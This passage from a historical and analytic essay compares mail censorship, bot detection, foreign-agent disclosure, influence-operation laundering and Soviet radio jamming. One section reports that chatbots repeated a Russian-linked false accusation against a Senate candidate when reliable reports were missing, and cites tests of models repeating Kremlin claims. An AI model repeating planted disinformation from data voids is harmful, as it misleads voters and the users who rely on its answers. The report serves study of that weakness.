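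The critics have the better evidence on spies and intelligence leads. But every part of the CIA agreed that the project was useful for learning about secret writing and foreign censorship methods. That work required Soviet mail to examine, but it did not justify opening a senator's letters.

The project was also illegal, because federal law forbade anyone except postal staff trying to find an address to open first-class mail without a warrant. CIA officials knew this. According to a 1962 memorandum, they could find no legal excuse if the public found out, and Glennon said he left the question out of his report because he assumed everyone understood. Secrecy made the project harder to assess and to stop. The project bypassed the CIA's normal approval process, and the 1961 reviewers couldn't work out its annual cost.

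The CIA's mail-opening program ended because the chief postal inspector, a former CIA officer, refused to cooperate after 15 February 1973 without approval from higher up. James Schlesinger, the CIA's new director, was not convinced that the results justified the risk and wanted the FBI to take over. The FBI declined because of the cost, the staff required and the danger of exposure.

### How the FBI used better clues

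The FBI had run its own more selective but equally unlawful programme. In March 1959 it questioned an illegal agent who described how such agents had to address letters to their superiors. FBI agents could then look for envelopes addressed this way without opening them.

From October 1959 the FBI screened more than 425,000 letters a week leaving New York for western Europe. It opened 1,011 in seven years, perhaps one in every 150,000. This search and a similar one in Washington identified three illegal agents. The FBI still opened hundreds of innocent people's letters for each agent it found, but the CIA's project opened more than 200 times as many letters and found no agents.

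The same clues failed when the FBI applied them to mail arriving in parts of New York where it thought agents might live. It opened about 2,350 letters in a year and found no agents. That mail may have contained fewer agents' letters, or the clues may not have suited it, since they came from instructions for writing to superiors, not for receiving replies. The method's success on one collection of mail did not show that it would work on another.

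### How Botometer made a score

Researchers had a similar difficulty with Botometer, which many used to count bots on Twitter. Gallwitz and Kreil (2022) explain how it worked in *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies*. Its developers trained a random forest, a large set of decision trees that each sort accounts by a series of questions and then vote. In 2019 the training data contained 57,155 accounts labelled as bots and 30,853 labelled as human. The program converted the result for each new account into a score from 0 to 1, which the website displayed on a scale from 0 to 5.

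Some of the labels were doubtful. The largest group of supposed bots came from a study of spammy and promotional accounts from 2009 and 2010, but the study did not describe them as run by software. Other accounts were counted as bots because they had joined "follow trains", in which human activists follow one another to gain followers quickly.

The score also depended on an assumed base rate. The ordinary score was calculated as if about half of all accounts were bots, and a second figure, introduced later, used 15%. If an account's features are four times as common among bots as among people, the account has an 80% chance of being a bot when half of all accounts are bots, a 41% chance when 15% are, and a 0.4% chance when one in a thousand is.

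Many studies collected the accounts discussing a topic, ran them through Botometer, and counted those above a chosen threshold as bots. Gallwitz and Kreil call this circular. To interpret a score, a researcher has to assume how common bots are, which is what the study is meant to measure. A researcher can get almost any answer by moving the threshold.

The circle can be broken by someone who knows the tool's error rates among the accounts being studied:

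true share of bots = (share flagged − f) / (r − f)

In 2017 the political scientists Tobias Keller and Ulrike Klinger used Botometer to study the Twitter followers of German political parties and classified 9.9% as bots. Any estimate of the true share depends heavily on the tool's false positive rate. If Botometer caught 80% of bots and wrongly flagged 5% of people, the true share would be 6.5%. If it wrongly flagged 9.9% of people, there might have been no bots.

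### Tests on known people and manual checks

Gallwitz and Kreil ran Botometer on the accounts of people whose identity was known. In April 2018, at the usual threshold of 2.5 out of 5, it classified 47% of the members of Congress on Twitter as bots. A year later the figure had fallen to 0.4%, possibly because the developers had added those accounts to the training data as examples of people. Results for other groups did not improve in the same way. In May 2019 the tool flagged 12% of Nobel laureates and 36% of staff at the German news agency dpa, and missed 61% of the bots in a public directory.

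Adrian Rauchfleisch and Jonas Kaiser tested Botometer more systematically, using five sets of verified bots and verified people. They found its scores imprecise, even though it had been trained on some of the same data, and warned that researchers in most studies would unknowingly count many people as bots and vice versa.

These groups may not resemble ordinary users, so Gallwitz and Kreil also repeated the study of German party followers. In May 2019 they found 521,991 followers who had posted at least once. With Keller and Klinger's stricter threshold of 3.8, Botometer classified 51.8% of them as bots, five times the share in 2017. A change in the tool is a more likely cause than a real increase of that size. They then took every 2,500th account from the list of supposed bots, examined the posts, timing and software of all 109, and found no social bots. They also found none among the other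 accounts they checked, including a list from the one research team that agreed to share its data.

Finding no bots among 109 flagged accounts is compatible with up to about 2.7% of all the flagged accounts being bots, which would be 7,300 accounts. Manual checks can also miss convincing bots, as the paid volunteers in the Rome study did. But Gallwitz and Kreil often found clear signs of a real person, such as a professional career, so undetected bots are unlikely to explain much of the result. The study is strong evidence against using these scores to count bots, but weaker evidence that there were hardly any bots.

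In reply, the tool's developers advised users to compare the spread of scores between groups instead of treating everyone above a threshold as a bot. This is better practice, but it works only if the tool makes similar mistakes in each group. The developers also kept retraining the tool. *Twitter Spam and False Accounts Prevalence, Detection and Characterization*, a survey by Emilio Ferrara, one of the developers, cites an independent test of the second version. That version caught between 92% and 99% of the bots in each of the three groups from the Rome study. It caught 92% of the campaign bots, while the original tool had found only 21%. According to the survey, a third version then dealt with the uneven results on other kinds of bot.

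These are good results, but they only measure the share of known bots the tool caught, and a detector that called every account a bot would catch 100%. They don't measure how many people the tool wrongly flagged as bots, which was the critics' main complaint.

In 2023 Chris Hays and co-authors at MIT traced part of the problem to the datasets. On most of the available collections of Twitter bots, a few simple yes-or-no questions identified bots almost as well as the most advanced detectors did. Detectors trained on some collections did poorly on others. They had evidently learned more about how each set of researchers gathered and labelled accounts than about how bots in general differ from people.

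The Botometer debate is now mostly about how to read older studies, because the tool has not scored new accounts since 2023. Researchers have since built detectors such as TRACE-Bot, which they test on stored datasets, while platforms use login and device records. Those records may well give better results, but outsiders can't check the platforms' false positive rates.

### Four remedies and what each loses

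A platform can raise its threshold and flag only the accounts with the strongest evidence against them. On the imaginary platform with 100,000 state-run accounts, suppose a stricter setting catches 50% of them and wrongly flags one innocent account in 10,000. It would flag 50,000 accounts rightly and 9,990 wrongly, raising precision from 9% to 83%, but it would miss half the state-run accounts. People also have to follow the stricter rule in daily use. FBI headquarters told its agents to open only letters with several suspicious features, but they often opened letters with just one, even a feature that might be found on most American mail.

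**Human review.** A platform could have people check every account its detector flags, much as senior British censors decided on the letters that examiners found suspicious. If reviewers correctly judged 90% of the state-run accounts and 90% of the innocent ones, they would leave 85,500 state-run and 99,900 innocent accounts flagged, for a precision of 46%. At five minutes each, checking all 1,094,000 flagged accounts would take about 91,000 hours.

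Reviewers may be much less accurate than that. The volunteers in the Rome study correctly identified 24% of the new bots and 92% of the genuine accounts. If reviewers did only as well, precision would reach just 22%, and they would clear three-quarters of the state-run accounts the detector had caught. Review also adds little if reviewers rely on the same clues as the detector or trust its score.

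A platform can wait until several linked accounts look suspicious before acting. If the detector wrongly flags 1% of innocent accounts, and its errors are independent, it would flag five or more accounts in an innocent group of 20 less than once in 700,000 groups. But errors are often related. Activists in a follow train behave alike, so a detector that wrongly flags one may wrongly flag them all. A platform that relies on groups will also miss an operator who uses a single influential account.

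People who know about a mistake can appeal it. British censors told people why they had returned a letter, whereas people whose mail the CIA opened received it about a day late and didn't know it had been opened. Since February 2024, the European Union's Digital Services Act has required most platforms to explain suspensions, accept complaints for at least six months and involve a person in deciding them.

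Appeals come after the harm, so a person suspended the week before an election may get the account back too late to take part in the debate. They also take a lot of staff time. If half of the 999,000 people wrongly flagged in the first example appealed, and each case took five minutes, staff would need about 42,000 hours. Operators of fake accounts can appeal too, and any explanation may help them avoid detection next time. Successful appeals show a platform only some of its mistakes, because many people will give up or open another account.

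## Naming the source: propaganda labels and trusted go-betweens

A screener who can't avoid mistakes may prefer disclosure, which means letting a message through but telling the audience who sent it. A wrongly labelled message still reaches its readers, while a wrongly suspended account stays silent until someone restores it. Disclosure can work against propaganda because people may discount an article when they learn that a foreign government paid for it.

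Senders usually get around disclosure by laundering a message, which means passing it through a trusted or independent-looking carrier to hide its source. Suppose an article is worth $100 to a government if readers think it is independent, and $40 if they know who paid for it. Laundering is then worthwhile if it costs less than $60. When readers take labels more seriously, senders gain more by avoiding them.

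### The 1938 register of foreign agents

In 1935 a US House committee that had investigated Nazi propaganda recommended a public register of people who worked as propagandists for foreign employers. Congress adopted the idea in 1938 as the Foreign Agents Registration Act. According to a 1943 Supreme Court ruling, the act required publicity agents and representatives of a "foreign principal", such as a government, party or company, to file their contracts with the State Department and state their pay and who contributed to it. Every six months they had to report what they had done "as agent of a foreign principal". Deliberately leaving out a required fact was a crime.

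The Act didn't ban propaganda, and at first it didn't require agents to label it. To identify the source, a reader had to know that the register existed and whose name to look up.

Before the United States entered the war, a senior postal official, Jesse Donaldson, told a House committee that the Post Office couldn't refuse propaganda without a new law. According to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency, Donaldson added that the department couldn't estimate how much propaganda it carried, because it had no right to examine first-class mail for it. One bill then before Congress would have allowed foreign propaganda in the mail only if it was plainly labeled with its origin.

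### Viereck and the congressional envelopes

George Sylvester Viereck, a German-born American poet and journalist, had taken German money to publish propaganda during the First World War. In September 1939 he registered under the Act as the correspondent of a Munich newspaper. He later filed his contract as an editorial writer for the German Library of Information, a German government agency. Time's *Safeguard for Viereck* puts his earnings from this work at more than $100,000. The registration form asked for a "comprehensive statement" of his business, but in three half-yearly reports in a row he wrote only "Author and journalist".

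He had also left out much of what he was doing. According to the Supreme Court's summary of the evidence, he controlled and financed a publishing house, Flanders Hall. Some of its books purported to come from French, Dutch or English sources but were translations of books from a propaganda office in Berlin. He helped form two committees, including the "Make Europe Pay War Debts Committee", and used them to distribute propaganda. He also helped write speeches for members of Congress.

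Members of Congress can send official mail free with a signature, called a frank, in place of a stamp. Once a legislator had given a speech, supporters could reprint it from the *Congressional Record* and mail it under the frank. Johnson (1968) says in *George Sylvester Viereck* that the committee on war debts used franks to send out hundreds of thousands of reprints. Their slogans included "no convoys, no war!", one of Viereck's contributions.

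George Hill, who had worked for Representative Hamilton Fish of New York for about 20 years, was the most revealing witness at the trial in early 1942. He admitted serving as handyman for a propaganda ring run by Viereck and a Washington publicist, according to Time's *The Memory of Fish*. He testified that Fish had introduced him to Viereck after a long private meeting. Viereck then told him to mail copies of an isolationist speech by Senator Ernest Lundeen of Minnesota, using Lundeen's frank. Fish supplied a list of about 100,000 names. Fish told the court he couldn't be sure whether he had made the introduction. Hill's credibility was limited because he had just been sentenced to prison for lying about whether he knew Viereck, but his testimony went against the employer he had been protecting.

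The frank saved the $3,000 it would have cost to post 100,000 letters at the ordinary three-cent rate, but it was probably more useful as a disguise. People who opened the envelope saw a speech by an American senator, and many of those on Fish's list presumably already trusted politicians who opposed the war.

The jury convicted Viereck in March 1942, and the judge sentenced him to two to six years in prison and a $1,500 fine, as Time reported. A year later the Supreme Court reversed the conviction by five votes to two. The trial judge had told the jurors they could convict even if Viereck had done the undisclosed work on his own behalf. But the Act required reports only on what he did "as agent", and Chief Justice Harlan Stone refused to read this as "while an agent". The Court also criticised the prosecutor for telling the jurors that the American people relied on them as they relied on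 the soldiers at Bataan.

Justice Hugo Black objected in dissent that it was extremely difficult to tell which of Viereck's activities were for Germany and which were for himself. On the majority's reading, an agent whose propaganda was discovered could always claim to have done it privately. Black described how propagandists work more accurately, but Stone answered that a court can't imprison someone for breaking a rule Congress had not written.

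After the ruling, a second jury convicted Viereck in July 1943, and he stayed in prison until May 1947. Congress had already amended the Act in April 1942. The amendments required agents to report all their business, required a label on foreign propaganda in the US mail, and moved enforcement from the State Department to the Justice Department.

The register allowed prosecutors to jail a paid propagandist without showing that any speech was false or that a senator had no right to give it. But it did almost nothing for the people who received the speeches. The indictment came in October 1941, months after Viereck had broken with his German employers. Anyone could have learned from his file that he worked for Germany, but someone reading a letter from Lundeen had no reason to look up Viereck. Even the 1942 label depended on the agent admitting involvement in the mailing.

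### Lamont and the reply card

From 1940, despite what Donaldson told Congress, postal officials seized and destroyed large shipments of Nazi propaganda from abroad. Knight First Amendment Institute's *Listeners' Rights in the Time of Propaganda* traces the legal justification to an opinion by Attorney General Robert Jackson, who combined the 1938 Act with the Espionage Act of 1917. The practice lapsed after the war, but officials revived it during the Korean War against communist publications, which they defined loosely. They held up *Chess for Beginners*, Russian classics and, in 1955, copies of *The Economist*. In 1960 a committee set up under the National Security Council recommended ending the programme. It could not conclude that delivering the mail would add a significant threat to national security. President Kennedy stopped the programme in 1961.

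Congress brought it back the next year in a milder form. The Post Office sent unsealed mail from designated communist countries through 10 or 11 screening points, where customs officers examined it. Sealed letters, subscriptions and mail for universities were exempt. If the officers judged an item to be "communist political propaganda", the Post Office held it and sent the addressee a card. If the addressee returned the card within 20 days, the Post Office delivered the item. Otherwise it destroyed the item and assumed the addressee didn't want similar publications in future. For a time it also kept a list of people who had asked to receive such material.

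In July 1963 Corliss Lamont, a philosopher and civil liberties campaigner, received a card about a copy of the *Peking Review* that he had not ordered. He sued instead of returning the card. The government replied that his lawsuit showed he wanted his mail, so it would deliver everything and there was nothing left to decide. It tried the same approach with Leif Heilberg, a San Francisco toolmaker waiting for a pamphlet in Esperanto, and a government lawyer handed him the pamphlet in the courtroom.

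The U.S. Supreme Court decided both cases in May 1965, and none of the eight justices who took part voted to uphold the law. Justice William Douglas based the decision narrowly on the requirement that addressees ask the government in writing for their own mail. A schoolteacher without tenure, or someone whose job required a security clearance, might not dare to ask for what officials had condemned as communist propaganda. The Court left open whether officials could inspect the mail or use that definition of propaganda. Justice William Brennan added that freedom of speech includes a right to receive publications, since a marketplace of ideas with "only sellers and no buyers" would be "barren".

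A modern filter that makes readers ask for a message shares some features with the mail rule in Lamont. Lamont doesn't stop a social media company from hiding a post behind a warning that people must click to remove, because the First Amendment restrains governments and not companies. A law that ordered the company to do this with foreign propaganda would be much easier to challenge, especially if officials could find out who had clicked. Its defenders could reply that a click is less trouble than a reply card and need not reveal anyone's name, but Brennan, at least, was unwilling to excuse an intrusion because it was minor.

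A label is easier to defend in court if the government doesn't also withhold the material. In *Meese v. Keene* (1987), a California state senator wanted to show three Canadian films that the Justice Department had classed as "political propaganda" under the 1938 Act. The Supreme Court upheld the classification, partly because the films could still circulate freely. The two rulings leave American officials considerable freedom to name a source, but much less to require that readers request its material.

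### Bot laws and labels on AI content

Some newer rules require that audiences be told when software runs an account or wrote a text, but this does not identify who is behind it.

| Rule | Who has to disclose | What the audience learns | Who falls outside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Act as amended in 1942 | Agents of foreign principals | That a foreign agent is distributing the material | A politician who repeats an agent's arguments independently |
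| California's bot law, in force since July 2019 | People who use bots to deceive someone about a sale or an election | That the account is a bot | A person running fake accounts by hand |
| Article 50 of the EU AI Act, applicable from 2 August 2026 | AI companies and those who publish AI content | That a chatbot is a machine, or that AI made certain content | A publisher whose editors review AI text and take responsibility for it |
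| Labels on X | The operator, for automation; X, for location | That an account is automated, or where it is based | A local influencer with a foreign paymaster |

California's law covers only accounts on which software performs all or nearly all the actions, so cyborg accounts may escape it. It also puts no duty on platforms and sets no penalty of its own. The AI-written letters against the San Francisco Bay Area's gas rule would apparently fall outside it too, because they were meant to influence a regulator rather than an election.

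Article 50 is broader. Companies must tell people when they are talking to an AI system, unless this is obvious, and must put a machine-readable mark, such as a watermark, on generated content. Those who publish deepfakes must disclose that they are artificial. Publishers must also disclose when text that informs the public about matters of public interest was written by AI, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. This exception makes sense for newspapers that use AI to tidy a reporter's draft, but it may also let an outlet publish a propagandist's AI-written article without a label if a real editor accepts it.

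X lets account operators decide whether to apply the automation label, so it mostly identifies bots whose owners are willing to disclose them. The location label is harder to avoid. X introduced it in November 2025, and users soon found that some popular accounts posing as American patriots were based abroad. X also admitted that some of the locations were wrong, and using a VPN can make the label inaccurate.

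Some evidence suggests that source labels change how people react if they notice them. In an experiment published in 2020, Jack Nassetta and Kimberly Gross showed people election misinformation from the Russian state broadcaster RT. A label disclosing RT's government funding reduced the misinformation's effect only when the label was too prominent to miss. After Twitter dropped its labels for state media in April 2023, engagement with English-language accounts of Russian, Chinese and Iranian outlets rose by about 70% in three months. It is unclear how much of this rise came from removing the labels, because Twitter also stopped limiting how widely it recommended those accounts.

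Governments that disclose their role often do it where few people will look. Lawfare describes news sites in Asia and the Middle East that acknowledged sponsorship by US Central Command, a military headquarters, but usually on an "About" page. Most readers came through social media posts that didn't mention the sponsorship, some of them from covert accounts. Like Viereck's registration, these notices disclosed the sponsor without informing most of the audience.

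Russia also seems to rely more on hidden sources now. Maitland and Lee (2025), in *400 and Counting*, analysed more than 400 false claims about the war in Ukraine and found that influence operations had overtaken official state media as the biggest source in 2025. This is consistent with displacement, but the shift can't be attributed to labels alone. The European Union had banned RT from broadcasting in 2022, and covert work may have become cheaper.

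### Eleven stories about Zelenskyy

Much of this hidden work comes from Storm-1516, a Russian campaign that researchers at Clemson University identified. DFRLab's *Storm-1516 operation targets the Baltic states* (2026) notes that it has been publicly linked to Russia's military intelligence service, the GRU. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network Storm-1516 is flooding the West with fake stories* (2026) reports that, according to Ukrainian intelligence, a GRU unit paid for the campaign's servers and AI tools. In early 2026 the campaign produced fake stories twice as fast as a year before. It typically plants a story on a website that imitates a news outlet, then spreads it through anonymous accounts on X, according to NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims.

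Darren Linvill of Clemson describes three steps of the laundering in the interview with Jackson and Hendrix. The campaign invents a story and puts it online. The campaign then uses influencers to introduce the story to communities that would like it to be true. If this succeeds, people there repeat the story without knowing where it came from. The team describes one such video in Lawfare. It showed masked men in uniforms without unit markings and was aimed at supporters of Donald Trump. Nothing in the video showed who had made it or where.

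The Clemson team measured how much attention this brings in a 2026 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. The 11 stories they studied appeared over about a year and a half and described President Zelenskyy's supposed purchases, including a villa, a Bugatti and a yacht.

The researchers measured the share of posts about Zelenskyy that contained each story's telltale word, for several weeks before the story appeared and again afterwards. The share for "yacht" started at almost zero, so nearly any rise could be attributed to the story. The method needs only post counts, which commercial monitoring services still supply, while the full text of millions of posts has become hard to get from X. The researchers also read a large sample of posts in full to check that nothing strange was distorting the counts.

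At the average share of 8%, a week with a million posts about Zelenskyy would include roughly 80,000 on the story. Linvill says any marketing company would celebrate such a result.

The figure could be too low because it leaves out people who discussed the story without using the chosen word, or too high because it includes any posts by the campaign's own accounts. It also doesn't show whether the 80,000 posts replaced other talk about Zelenskyy or added to it. The bigger problem is that the figure may not apply to the rest of the campaign, because the researchers chose well-documented stories, and stories that nobody noticed are less likely to be documented. The 8% is good evidence that laundering can work very well, but it probably overstates how well laundering works on average.

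### Invented journalists and a front institute

The operators of the two "false front" operations that OpenAI exposed in October 2026 went further and invented their go-betweens. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that the Iranian operation used seven fictitious journalists to offer articles about the US-Iran conflict to real publications. About a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 of these articles between July 2025 and October 2026. One "freelance writer", Ervin B. Hoskins, appeared in Daily Kos, Middle East Monitor and a small Florida newspaper, according to *Iran's Borrowed Faces* (Mina, 2026).

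The same operators also used ChatGPT to write batches of social media comments, which allows a rough comparison of laundered and unlaundered messages. The comments attracted few likes, views or replies. One of the outlets that ran the articles had nearly two million Facebook followers. Nobody has reported how many people actually read the articles, but using an outlet's existing audience evidently gave the operators a much better chance of reaching people than trying to build their own.

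The Russian operation described in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin's Network* (Lautman, 2026) ran a "Social Research Center" that claimed to study the Indian diaspora in Latin America. Its local staff did genuine research and apparently did not know that they worked for Russians. The operators mainly wanted to damage Ukraine's reputation in the region. They made fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, and they tricked schools into holding events that could serve as anti-Ukrainian propaganda.

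OpenAI rated the operation's impact at Category 5, the first it had disrupted at that level, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). Some of what the company knows comes from the operators' reports to a superior, whom they had good reason to impress. But some of the false claims spread far enough to draw fact-checks and official denials.

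AI played a modest part in both cases. The operators mostly used ChatGPT to polish text, write pitches and handle paperwork, and OpenAI found that the operations "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age". A fake institute can also fill its website without a language model. Security Affairs' *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation* reports that 34 of 36 sampled articles were copied from elsewhere on the website of the supposed Israeli expert community that OpenAI exposed in August 2026.

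### The Talarico video

On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video appeared that falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate, of misconduct. It was probably AI-generated, and researchers linked it to Storm-1516. More than 850,000 people viewed it within a day, before X suspended the account, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*.

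By the next morning, Google's Gemini and AI Overview and Microsoft's Copilot were repeating the accusation to people who asked about it. AI Overview cited pages that didn't mention the matter. Chatbots search the web for recent events, and in the first hours after a story appears there may be no reliable report for them to find, a gap researchers call a data void. Search engines have had the same weakness for years, but they list pages with visible sources, whereas a chatbot answers in its own words.

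The Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) tested the weakness more systematically. Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large each repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70% of 128 answers. The researchers deliberately asked about topics with little mainstream coverage, so the rate for ordinary questions should be far lower. In the Talarico case, we don't know how many people saw the chatbots' answers, and there may have been few compared with the video's own audience.

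### Is this what Viereck did?

Viereck's books with false origins resemble the Iranian bylines, and his committees resemble the Russian research centre. The franked speeches most resemble Storm-1516's use of influencers, since both used real people with their own audiences. In these last two cases, a label naming the person who delivered the message would have been accurate, because the speech really was Lundeen's and an American influencer's account really is based in America.

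Viereck and Storm-1516 spread different kinds of messages, though. Whether to send convoys to Britain was a matter of opinion, and some of the legislators opposed it anyway. Learning that a German agent had helped with the speech was about the only thing that could have changed how a reader judged it. But a reporter can check the claim that Zelenskyy's wife bought jewellery at Cartier without finding out who started it. Disclosing the source therefore matters less against Storm-1516 than it did against Viereck, and correcting the story quickly matters more.

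Viereck also needed help from people who knew him. He met Fish and gave instructions to Hill, who later testified about both men. By contrast, the editors who published Hoskins had dealt only with an invented person, and the staff in Latin America did not know who their real employer was.

The comparison is weakest for the chatbots. Viereck chose to use the frank, but it isn't clear that Storm-1516 was targeting chatbots, which may have picked up a story meant for voters on X. Google and Microsoft can also correct an answer for everyone who asks later, whereas nobody could have recalled 100,000 letters.

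Finally, Viereck lived where an American court could try him. In 2024 US prosecutors charged two employees of RT with conspiring to violate the same 1938 Act by secretly funding a company that paid popular American commentators, but both were at large when the charges were announced.

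## The cost of blocking: radio jamming, spam and cheap text

American prosecutors could put Viereck on trial, but the Soviet Union couldn't arrest announcers in London or Munich, so it jammed their broadcasts so that its citizens would hear only noise. A state can jam broadcasts without knowing who is listening, but it has to keep paying for as long as they continue.

### When a screener can afford to go on

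Suppose a sender makes 100 attempts a day at $1 each, and the screener stops 80 of them at $10 each. The other 20 get through, so each delivered message costs the sender $5. The cost ratio is the screener's $10 per message stopped divided by the sender's $5 per message delivered, which is 2. In total, the screener spends $800 a day and the sender spends $100.

A screener with $1,000 a day can afford this. But if the sender makes 200 attempts, stopping 80% of them would cost $1,600. The screener can afford to stop only 100, so the other 100 get through at a cost to the sender of $2 each, and the ratio rises to 5. By doubling its spending, the sender gets five times as many messages through.

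A rich state can keep paying for screening despite a high ratio if it cares enough about the result. A sender also has a limit, and one who valued a message at only $4 would have stopped when the price reached $5.

According to the *Report to Hungarian Politburo on Jamming of Western Radio* (October 1963), jamming cost Hungary 40 million forints a year. It was 30% effective from 5 to 9 a.m., 80% effective until 3 p.m. and 10% effective from then until 1 a.m. The average over those 20 hours was 35%, but jamming was weakest in the evening, when most people listened. Hungary's allies helped mainly during the day because they needed their transmitters for their own jamming in the evening. Reaching 80% in the mornings and evenings would have required an investment of 500 to 600 million forints, at least 12 times the annual cost.

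The minutes of the Hungarian Politburo (1963) record the argument that followed. Béla Biszku wanted to go on jamming some stations, arguing that in difficult times rumours on foreign radio cost the country more than 40 million forints. That loss would have justified jamming that stopped the rumours, but the jamming was only 10% effective and plainly didn't stop them. János Kádár, the party leader, later complained that "in reality we are not jamming their stations" and wanted either to pay for jamming that worked or to stop. He proposed ending it on 1 January 1964, after consulting Hungary's allies.

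### Local jammers and the open countryside

Shortwave signals bounce off the ionosphere, an electrically charged layer of the upper atmosphere, and return to earth hundreds or thousands of kilometres away. A station in western Europe could therefore reach deep into the Soviet Union, and officials there could not stop the signal on its way. They could only jam it by transmitting a second signal on the same frequency near the listener.

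*Radio Jamming in the Soviet Union* (Pleikys, 2006) describes two kinds of jamming transmitter. Long-range jammers, with a power of 50 to 500 kilowatts, bounced their signals off the ionosphere, so they had to stand 500 to 3,000 kilometres from the area they covered. Local jammers needed only 1 to 20 kilowatts and sent their signals along the ground for about 30 kilometres. Operators, most of them women, searched the dial at a listening post a few kilometres away. When they heard a forbidden station clearly, they phoned the transmitter staff with the frequency to jam.

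Local jamming worked better than long-range jamming, but it needed equipment in every city. The *Memorandum to Central Committee from Politburo Members Ligachev and Chebrikov on Jamming* (1986) counted 81 cities with local jammers and 13 long-range centres. If the jammers in each city had a range of 30 kilometres, they covered about 1% of the Soviet Union. The long-range centres covered about 30% of its territory, but less reliably. Together, the local jammers and long-range centres covered regions with 100 to 130 million people, less than half the population.

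Ukraine had 307 jamming transmitters in 1982, but 16 of its 25 regions had no local jammers. According to the Lviv Center's *Ministry of Communications of the Ukrainian SSR on Jamming Foreign Radio Stations*, Ukraine's communications minister told the party that reliably covering the regional capitals and large cities would take three times as many transmitters, which would still have left the villages uncovered.

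### How broadcasters and listeners responded

Broadcasters could exploit this need for equipment in every city, because each frequency they added required only one more transmitter of their own but might require the Soviet Union to add one in each of dozens of cities. After Soviet jamming increased sharply in April 1949, the BBC dropped its other Russian broadcasts and sent the same bulletins through all its available transmitters at once, according to *British surveillance of postwar Soviet radio jamming* (2024). George Jacobs, a frequency manager at the Voice of America (VOA), the US government's foreign broadcaster, recalled in VOA (2002) that it had at times used close to 100 transmitters simultaneously for its Russian programmes, twice a day.

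Broadcasters also changed frequencies, but Soviet monitors soon retuned the jammers, and listeners could lose the station too. Repeating programmes was more useful, because someone who missed the news at six might hear it at eight. Broadcasters also made use of dusk, which reaches the east first. After dark, the ionosphere reflects higher frequencies less well, so for a while each evening a western station could use a frequency that no longer worked for a jammer a few thousand kilometres further east.

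Radio Beijing sometimes played its Russian programmes backwards, and the jammers left those frequencies alone. Soviet monitors taped the programmes, reversed them and sent transcripts to the KGB, but the broadcasts probably reached few people outside the government. Voice of America took a more practical approach by putting news that had been jammed in Russian into its English programmes, which the Soviet Union never jammed. This helped only listeners who understood English.

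Listeners learned where to find a signal. The Press' *Russian jamming fails to block radio* (1980) reports that they tried one wavelength after another and sometimes picked up foreign stations under bridges and in river valleys, where the local jammer was weak. Many Muscovites also spent their weekends in the countryside.

Soviet officials estimated that up to 20 million radios in the country could receive foreign stations, according to *Measures to Vigorously Counteract Hostile Radio Propaganda Directed at the Soviet Population* (1960), a report to the Communist Party's Central Committee. Disabled veterans and radio amateurs charged 250 roubles to add a shortwave band to a set that lacked one. Some approached customers in Moscow's department stores.

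Three years later, Nikita Khrushchev proposed making radios that could receive only Soviet stations. The record of the CC CPSU Presidium (1963) shows that the leadership had already ordered something similar, but the trade ministry had objected that nobody would buy a radio without shortwave. Leonid Brezhnev noted that Soviet factories had made nine million shortwave sets, which meant the state was supplying radios that could receive the broadcasts it was trying to jam.

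The 1960 report also found a problem that jamming couldn't solve. Moscow's evening news reached Chita, in eastern Siberia, at one in the morning, while VOA was on the air there at ten at night. The report called for better-timed Soviet news. In 1964 the state founded Mayak, a station that broadcast news and popular music. *Impact of Western Broadcasting to the USSR* (Parta, 2007) describes it as a domestic alternative to foreign radio. Engineers also transmitted a distorted version of Mayak as jamming noise.

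### The KGB's test of April 1959

From 8 to 15 April 1959, the KGB checked reception in 13 large cities and their suburbs, and in 21 other towns. According to its report, *On the State of Jamming anti-Soviet Radio Programs of Foreign Radio Stations* (1959), VOA was audible in most of them. In the suburbs of Kiev, jammers failed to cover VOA's Russian programme on eight frequencies between 5:30 and 6 a.m., and the BBC was audible on 11 frequencies a little later.

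The test is unusually good evidence because the screener carried it out and kept the results secret. The results also fit how jamming works, since many of the failures were in suburbs and smaller towns. But the communications ministry ran the jammers, so the KGB was reporting on another department's failures and had less reason to play them down. The report also doesn't give the share of all programmes that people could hear. A listener needed only one clear frequency, but had to find it and be awake at the right time.

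### What Soviet travellers said

Western researchers couldn't survey people inside the Soviet Union, so they interviewed Soviet citizens visiting other countries. Parta (2007) draws on more than 50,000 such interviews, conducted from 1972 to 1990 for Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty, a US-funded broadcaster. Its Radio Liberty service concentrated on Soviet affairs and was the jammers' main target.

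Travellers were not typical of Soviet adults, so the researchers used a computer simulation developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to project the travellers' answers onto the whole adult population. For example, suppose educated urban men make up half of the travellers but a fifth of Soviet adults, and that 30% of them listen, compared with 10% of everyone else. Then 20% of the sample listens, but the estimate for the population is 14%.

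This corrects for differences between groups but not within them. An educated man whom the state allowed to travel may have listened more, or less, than a similar man who stayed at home. Parta (2007) acknowledges in *Who Were the Listeners and What Did They Hear?* that travellers were probably much more interested in politics than the average citizen. Some may also have hidden their listening from a stranger, and the broadcaster paying for the research would have welcomed large audience figures.

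Later evidence supports the general size of the estimates. Surveys by Russian institutes in the early 1990s suggested that 30% to 40% of adults had listened to Western radio at some time during the Cold War, and Soviet archives also pointed to large audiences. Parta doesn't claim these comparisons formally prove the method.

From 1978 to 1990, about 25% of Soviet adults heard Western radio in an average week. Radio Liberty alone reached between 5% and 10% for most of that time. Jamming of the station ended in November 1988, and its weekly reach was about 15% to 16% in 1989 and 1990.

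*Trends in Listening to Western Broadcasters in the USSR* (Parta, 2007) gives more detailed figures of 10% in 1988 and 16.8% in the second half of 1989. If jamming explained the whole difference, it had been keeping away 40% of Radio Liberty's potential audience. But political upheaval in this period also gave Soviet citizens new reasons to want news about their own country.

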